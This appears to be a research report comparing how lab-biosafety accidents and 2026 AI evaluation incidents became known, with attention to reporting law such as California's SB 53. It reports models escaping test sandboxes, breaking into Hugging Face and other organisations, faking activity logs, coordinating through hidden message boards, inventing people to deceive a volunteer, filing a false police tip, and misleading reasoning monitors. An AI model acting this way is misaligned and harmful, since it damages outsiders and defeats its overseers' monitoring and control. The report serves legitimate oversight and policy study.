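The CDC's analysis of select agent reports from 2004 to 2010 found 11 infected workers and no deaths. The agency said this was far below the general rate of work-related illness in scientific research, according to Fox News (2015). The comparison is reassuring about known harm to staff but less informative about the rare accident that could start an outbreak, which is what worries critics of pandemic virus research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute, argued that the consequences of the ferret bite could have been gigantic even if the risk was 0.1%.

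Biosafety officials mostly replied that their precautions had worked. In 2010, a machine for sterilising waste at the University of California, Irvine, leaked and potentially exposed eight people to the SARS virus. A spokesman said the eight had worn the right equipment and nobody caught the virus. The machine had also already reached a temperature that probably killed it. Andrea Ladd, Wisconsin's director of biological safety, said its flu laboratory had never had an event that put the public at risk. Rebecca Moritz, who worked in the same office in 2013, thought the NIH had overreacted because of the political row over Kawaoka's research. The NIH denied that politics played any part.

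Cook said that the student at Washington University recovered within days. She also considered two needle injuries there in 2017, both involving mice infected with chikungunya, a success because the workers reported them immediately and neither was infected. The NIH still "strongly" recommended more training. Cook had a point about the reporting, since it gave the university a chance to prevent any spread through mosquitoes. The student in 2016 had gone about her life during the days when a mosquito could most easily have picked up the virus from her, and a species that can carry it was common in southern Missouri.

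Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, thought the NIH should have used the 2016 infection to warn other laboratories. The agency conceded that it had issued no guidance afterwards. The secrecy therefore hid the accident from the people best able to prevent a repeat, as well as from the public.

HHS OIG's survey suggested that fear of publicity can also discourage reporting, and GAO reported that fear of losing grants may do the same. After the dispute with the NIH, a training slide at Wisconsin told staff that they "cannot have more accidents" but "MUST report any incidents, even the most minor". The warning against more accidents could have discouraged staff from reporting them.

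## AI models on real systems during tests, 2026

Since state records laws don't cover private AI companies, outsiders usually learn of a company's accident only if the company announces it, an employee talks, or somebody notices the effects. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that their models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. A British government institute announced a similar incident in its own testing. The earliest known break-in happened in January, and the public heard about it in September.

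### Why testers seal off a hacking test

A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can break into computer systems. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, to decide what safeguards it needs. In a common format called capture the flag, testers invent a scenario, hide secret information on another machine, and tell the model to break in and get it by any method. They usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, because they would hide what the model can do.

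A model in such a test does much the same things to a fake target as a criminal hacker would do to a real one, and it can do them to real targets if it can reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these tests also favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, so even a rare lapse will probably happen eventually. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment by default, leaving only a connection to the model, and to check the seal before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for answers elsewhere.

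Cutting a test off from the internet makes it less realistic, because real attackers have internet access, so the British institute left its connection open. OpenAI blocked direct access but let its models fetch software through an internal service, and the models got out through it.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had left a test environment and reached the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. The models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and according to OpenAI they broke into Hugging Face to cheat by finding the solutions.

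Hugging Face had already noticed an intruder and told the public on 16 July (Willison 2026, blog post), but nobody had yet connected the breach with OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
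|---|---|
| 8 July | The models reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Counted from 8 July, OpenAI took 12 days to recognise what had happened and one more to publish it, a disclosure lag of 13 days. The public learned of the break-in sooner, five days after it began, through Hugging Face's notice. That notice did not identify whose models were involved, so it could not have resolved a forecasting question about OpenAI.

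OpenAI's first announcement correctly credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but didn't mention that luck played a part. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure that, by OpenAI's account, played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. Even without the alert, Hugging Face would probably have soon traced the intrusion to OpenAI. The prompt announcement is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if no outsider could find out.

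Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had also seen earlier signs of trouble. On 26 May, models in training got onto the internet through the same internal service, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that models had taken administrator-level control of the service. They shut it down, made repairs, and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, but models reached the internet again the next day.

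The lags look very different if the unauthorised internet access in May is counted as the incident. Somebody at OpenAI recognised the access almost at once, but the public did not learn about it until August. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It said the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July how significant the models' behaviour was.

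On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more accounts during other tests.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

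Four of the six runs belonged to one incident. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. Fifteen real computers ran it in the hour or so before the library's automatic defences removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's web application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

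Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company realising.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July, so the earliest went undetected for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, six days after identifying the incidents. It did not say when its senior managers learned of them, so it is unclear how much of the six-day delay came before they knew and how much came after.

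Anthropic had held the evidence since April in its transcripts, which record what a model does and the reasoning it writes out. Reviewers found the incidents within about a day of starting to look. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6), and a 1% sample about a 6% chance. Even if the sample had included one, a reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

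By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. If Anthropic hadn't searched, the public would probably never have heard about at least those two cases. The library found and removed the harmful software, but this did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

### The UK institute's test

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* about a test of its own. AISI had set seven models to work on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

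Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

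AISI detected the incident after three days and published a week later, for a total disclosure lag of ten days. That was quick, but detection again involved some luck. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and the team then read what the model had been doing. If the model had used only ordinary connections, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

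AISI stressed that no model had escaped, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. A forecasting question about a model escaping its test environment should therefore resolve "No" for this incident, and one about unauthorised actions against outsiders should resolve "Yes". The "No" doesn't make the incident less serious than all of Anthropic's cases, since inventing people to deceive a stranger is arguably worse than some of what happened in them.

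Anthropic also found this behaviour far less often than AISI did, in about one run in 23,500 compared with nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Neither figure is a general rate. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. AISI's models all had internet access, and mistakes in some of its instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The nine AISI runs also weren't independent, because one model left accounts and instructions online that later models found and used.

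### A fourth incident and a revised explanation

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The July review had missed it. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search its records, and the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

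The January incident went undetected for at least six months, and the public learned of it between 221 and 251 days after it happened. If a forecasting question had asked whether a Claude model would break into a real organisation's systems by 30 June 2026, an administrator would have resolved it "No" on 1 July, even though such break-ins had already happened at least twice.

Anthropic then widened its search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins of this type. Finding the four known cases is only a modest test of the method, though, because the people who designed the search knew what those cases looked like, and because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still catch all four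 about 6% of the time.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' dispositions. Its main evidence was that the models had said they were in a simulation. In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements as evidence of their beliefs. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

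Experiments supported the change. Researchers edited the evidence the models saw, then restarted them from points partway through the original runs. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

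The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism, may have been luck. The harm in the Opus 4.7 case also looked worse in the September account. Anthropic wrote in July that the model had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. According to the September account, it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A question about whether an AI model had destroyed a company's data could have resolved differently depending on which account the administrator read.

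There was still reason to blame the set-up. Anthropic had told the models something false about their situation, and it still believed that none of this would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. But an offline test would only have prevented the models from doing damage, and Mythos 5's behaviour in the reruns is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

Anthropic ran its newer monitoring tools on the old transcripts. The tools that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Some of the tools that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor reached the same conclusion. Developers have far too many transcripts for people to read, so they depend heavily on automated reviewers. If a model's own account misleads those reviewers, developers may take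 longer to notice the next incident.

### OpenAI's six further cases

A week later OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and put files on the public internet. At least one of the six was not entirely new, because OpenAI's August report had already described models leaving each other messages through an internal service.

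An incident from October 2025 became public on 16 September 2026, a lag of 320 to 350 days. The lag was much shorter for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI considered its most severe incident of this kind. Less serious incidents may take longer to come out because no victim is asking questions and the company may not at first consider them incidents.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case. OpenAI says it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. An employee who thinks a case should be published but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

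The deadlines are welcome but cover only part of the delay. They don't apply to incidents that nobody has flagged, and complex cases involving other organisations, probably including something like the Hugging Face breach, follow a slower process. Security and legal obligations can also hold back details. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

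### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents, which Anthropic considered much less severe than the break-ins. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and evaded the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

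One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July and carrying them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and did not forward it to detectives.

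The police knew nothing about the bogus tip from an Anthropic AI model until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the message in the site's records. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police complained Anthropic had not informed them for months.

The tip wasted hardly any police time, and nobody noticed it because of the spam filter. But the filter had not identified the message as AI-written. A harmful false tip could have reached the site the same way, and until October the police had no reason to look for either kind.

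Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public could identify Philadelphia because its police spoke publicly about the case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) covered it before Anthropic published its report. A victim can disclose an incident only if someone has told it, but once a developer does so, the developer no longer fully controls when the story comes out or how much detail the public gets.

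| Incident | Began | Recognised | First public account | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, earliest of six | October 2025 | not given | 16 September 2026 | 320–350 days |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January 2026 | August or early September | 9 September | 221–251 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of three | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July (naming OpenAI) | 13 days |
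| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | by 7 October | by 9 October | at most 83 days |
| AISI test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August | 10 days |

### What self-reported incidents can show

The disclosures clustered between July and October, but several of the incidents were much older. An alert led to OpenAI's announcement, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic then found the January case while preparing those records for METR. Much of the rise in reports from July came from companies starting to look for incidents, so a chart of incidents by publication date would make it look as if models suddenly began misbehaving that month.

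Everything the public knows in detail about these incidents comes from self-reports by AISI and by developers that chose to investigate and publish, regardless of what the law required of them. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have raised the alarm without being told of an incident, and in its first notice it could not say whose models were responsible.

Anthropic deserves some credit for candour. The two organisations it reached in July did not know about the break-ins, so it could probably have kept quiet about them. In September it also published a correction that made its models look worse. Both actions are better evidence of willingness to disclose than OpenAI's July announcement, which came when Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

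The six days between recognition and publication in July are a poor guide to how fast developers generally publish, because a company chose to publish these incidents and did so just after a competitor had made a similar announcement. The companies also decided what to search for and judged the severity of each case themselves.

Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. If a developer has reported no incidents and has not announced a search, the lack of reports is very weak evidence that none occurred, since Anthropic also had no break-ins of this kind to report until it looked for them. The known cases are best treated as a minimum.

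METR's reviews could provide a partial check, but each depends on an invitation, so METR can't examine a developer that hasn't asked it to. In September Anthropic said it had signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks, ending around early November unless extended. METR also worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a review of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said the two would publish their findings independently. AISI planned a METR review too, but had not settled the scope when it published its report.

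## Confidential incident reporting for AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2026 incidents largely by choice. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report certain serious incidents to the state. The law keeps these reports confidential, much as Congress did with select agent reports. State officials say SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

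### Who must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's civil penalty applies only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, counting affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report therefore faces no fine under this law.

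The law encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models but does not require it. This gap has already mattered for Anthropic's July disclosure. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told state legislators in August that one of the models in the disclosure was not a frontier model, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

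Outsiders may also struggle to tell which companies are covered, because they would need to know how much computing power each company has used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions each year and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which require a death or bodily injury. One is for harm caused by someone accessing, altering or taking a model's weights without authorisation, and the other is for harm caused by a developer losing control of a model.

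Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true also counts. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
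- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The remaining kind is deception, which counts even if no one is hurt. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

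Under these definitions, if thieves copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt as a result. SB 53 will therefore probably be little help to a forecaster with a question about stolen weights. The law's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but it only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

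Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. Legislators responded to opponents by limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

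### Would the July incidents have qualified?

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold and that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary. In September a Cal OES spokesperson told the news site Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

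Snow did not go through the four clauses. On a plain reading, the three that require harm don't apply to the OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI incidents, because no public account describes an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. In late August, METR and Redwood Research published their review of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had come across a secret message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring.

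The exception for evaluations may not help OpenAI either. It applies only to the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

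The remaining question is whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents attacked a real company while falsifying records, and that the law counts evading a developer's control as one way to cause a catastrophe. Both positions are arguable because the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

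It is unclear whether officials had considered this clause. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published, and his exchange with legislators about the thresholds covered deaths, damage, computing power and spending. The California Assembly's briefing paper for the legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omitted the deception clause from its summary of what developers must report. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack. His view of the clause matters more than Snow's because only his office can sue for the penalty.

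The clause covers only deception of the developer, so Anthropic's incidents fit it less well. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that people had left open, and the company described their behaviour as reckless, which is different from deceiving the developer. Mythos 5 invented people in AISI's test, but it did so to pressure an outside volunteer.

Even if the law had applied, it would probably not have sped up the announcements, because it would have given each company 15 days to tell the state. OpenAI told the public one day after linking its models to the break-in, and Anthropic did so six days after identifying its first three incidents.

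According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI in September to a previously undisclosed case from May in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local wrote that SB 53 covered neither this case nor the Hugging Face break-in. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the break-in would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

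### Deadlines and recipients

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As under the select agent rules, the deadline runs from discovery, so it does not shorten the time between an incident and its discovery.

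An incident report under SB 53 can be brief. Cal OES has to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Anthropic's own incidents looked considerably worse in its September account than in its July one, and the law would have let it leave the state with the July version.

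Members of the public can also report incidents, using the same confidential portal as developers, which Cal OES describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

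At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but gave no number.

### What the public gets

The public can't obtain individual reports from Cal OES, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account.

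From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't mention publication, but the state keeps a public register of such reports with a space for links. In August 2026 that register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report and gave 1 January 2027 as the first due date.

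If Cal OES keeps to that schedule, it will publish its totals faster than the Federal Select Agent Program does. An incident reported in early January 2026 would appear in a total about a year later. Delays would be longest for incidents around the new year. A developer that discovered an incident on 20 December 2026 could lawfully report it on 4 January 2027, too late for a report issued on 1 January, so the incident would first appear in the total due in January 2028. Incidents that Cal OES has not finished reviewing could take even longer to appear.

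The first total of critical safety incidents could well be zero. Cal OES considers that the Hugging Face break-in fell short of the threshold, so it could accurately report none for a year in which AI models broke into several organisations. Readers who don't know the definition could mistake that for good news, as they could with the select agent report for 2012, which listed no confirmed releases.

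Anonymity is also harder to provide in the AI industry. In 2024, 230 organisations were registered to hold select agents, and many unregistered ones also reported releases, so a total reveals little about any one of them. The legislators' briefing paper names only four companies as leading developers of frontier systems: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If Cal OES reported one loss of control during internal testing, journalists would have only a few companies to ask. Cal OES could avoid this by publishing only a number, or by describing incidents too vaguely to suggest where they happened. The law pushes it towards giving less detail, since the report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

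### Side by side with the select agent rules

| | Select agent rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft, loss or release, including exposures that make nobody ill | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | Notice within 24 hours of discovery, full form within seven days | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
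| Recipient | The CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Secrecy | Federal agencies may not release notifications under the Freedom of Information Act | Reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act |
| Publication | Annual totals, released since 2016 | Annual anonymised totals, first due 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $250,000 for an individual, $500,000 for an organisation | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

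The two schemes are about equally secretive but differ greatly in what they collect. If laboratories had to report only the releases that made someone ill, the total for 2024 would have been zero instead of 273. The regulator would never have heard about the needlesticks and spills that might help it prevent a worse accident.

SB 53 has the higher maximum fine but applies it to much richer organisations. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. Fines also work poorly when staff sincerely believe that an incident isn't reportable, as the CDC's flu accident showed, and the deception clause makes that belief easy to hold.

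SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers can't retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The new protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain colleagues, but not to journalists. The attorney general's annual report on these disclosures can give no detail beyond anonymised totals.

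### The arguments over confidentiality

The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. In the July break-in, for example, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, according to KQED, and a public report describing such a flaw before it was fixed would help criminals. Reports might also reveal an unreleased model's capabilities to competitors. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid with the state, just as it may make laboratories more candid.

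Critics object that the secrecy goes too far. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters pointed out that even the versions sent to legislators may have redactions for trade secrets, and that the public won't learn from the anonymised totals which models are dangerous. KQED concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

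The security argument is convincing at first but weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw. SB 53 sets no date after which a report loses its exemption.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is sound in general but fits SB 53 badly. Confidentiality is most useful for near misses, which a company could otherwise keep to itself, but the law mostly doesn't require companies to report those. It mainly protects reports of incidents with deaths or enormous losses, which would be hard to hide anyway. The law also exempts assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and reports from protected employees from disclosure, but the only incident reports it exempts are those of a "critical safety incident". On a plain reading, a developer that volunteered a report of a lesser incident to Cal OES could not rely on SB 53 to keep it secret, though an exemption in another law might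 apply. A cautious lawyer could therefore reasonably advise the developer not to report the incident.

A list of harms written in advance may also miss new kinds of incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that models can show unexpected capabilities after release and so cause kinds of incident that nobody anticipated.

Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably help the state more than anything it received under SB 53. That is likely true of the July incidents, but voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and the reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who tracks the industry's transparency, told CalMatters that only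 three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents.

OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but in August it called for the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) urged California, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state could do that without disclosing anything more to the public.

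### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will not produce any public information about incidents in 2026, because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley that also gives the effective date. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the terms agreed in December 2025, they had 72 hours to report after determining that an incident had occurred, and the office would publish annually, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*. On that schedule, the public could learn of an incident long after the state did.

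Illinois has passed a similar law, making it the third state with such rules by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). KPMG's *State AI safety laws* shows that Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The provision doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, and it sets no deadline for informing the public of an incident. The Act also obliges the authorities to protect confidential information.

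### Federal changes

Federal rules could make the state totals less complete or end them. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. That standard need not require developers to report anything to California, so their incidents could be missing from the state's annual count. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

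One version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post supports adding a sentence to tie the override to the new federal duties. Without it, a court could strike down the bill's transparency requirements but leave the override in force, with nothing to replace the state laws. On 9 September, Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

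## What the biological and AI cases share, and where they differ

The laws on select agents and on AI incidents both keep individual reports secret, so the best evidence on how accidents become known is still a handful of well-documented cases. In four of the five cases with enough dates to compare, it took longer for anyone to notice the accident than to report and publish it.

### Five cases side by side

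| Case | Detection lag | Reporting lag (to the regulator) | Publication lag | Longest step | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC anthrax extracts, 2014 | 8 days | 0 days | 6 days | Detection | A stuck autoclave door sent a test plate back to the incubator, where bacteria grew |
| CDC bird flu, 2014 | 126 days | 47 days | 2 days | Detection | Chickens died at the laboratory that received the virus |
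| Earliest live Dugway shipments, 2004 | more than 10 years | 0 days | at most 6 days | Detection | A recipient tested a sample that came without a certificate |
| Texas A&M brucellosis, 2006 | 66 days | just under a year | close to 0 | Reporting | The worker fell ill, and campaigners later requested university records |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three July 2026 cases | 85–114 days | not given | at most 6 days | Detection | Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's announcement |

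The time taken to detect the incident made up about 57% of the disclosure lag for the anthrax extracts, 72% for the bird flu, at least 93% for Anthropic's incident and nearly all of it for Dugway. It made up only about 16% at Texas A&M, because university officials knew about the infection for almost a year before they told the CDC.

Dugway's reporting lag is zero only because the count starts on the day the Maryland company told the CDC, although Dugway's own staff had seen warning signs years earlier. No reporting lag is given for Anthropic because it apparently had no legal duty to tell a regulator. Anthropic also has not said when its senior managers found out.

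### Faults nobody was looking for

Detection took so long partly because people trusted safeguards that had failed. They thought the anthrax was dead, the flu virus was mild and Anthropic's tests were offline. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* reaches a compatible conclusion about laboratories worldwide. It calls for earlier detection and more systematic reporting, and notes that a laboratory may record an accident in its ledger without national authorities ever learning of it.

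Five cases can't establish that undetected accidents are more common than concealed ones. Successfully concealed accidents would not be in the table, and the Dugway case involved both kinds of failure, since some staff there manipulated documents. The cases do show that honest staff are not enough to make accidents known quickly.

### Outsiders, luck and searches

Routine checks missed all five incidents. Laboratory tests at the CDC and Dugway gave false reassurance, inspectors visited Texas A&M before anyone knew of the infection, and Anthropic reviewed only a sample of its transcripts.

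The four biological accidents came to light through luck, illness or an outsider. Anthropic's case fits this pattern less well, because the company found the break-ins by looking for them. But it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and neither of the two victims it first reached had noticed anything.

Other disclosures also prompted searches. The Maryland company's warning led the Army to have Dugway's remaining batches retested, and the Texas A&M case led reporters to look for accidents at other laboratories. The bird flu contamination supports this pattern less strongly, because the anthrax inquiry probably only made it public sooner.

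By the end of August, METR had done an initial scan of its own AI evaluations and had no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders (METR, 2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's initial scan missed a break-in.

### First accounts and later ones

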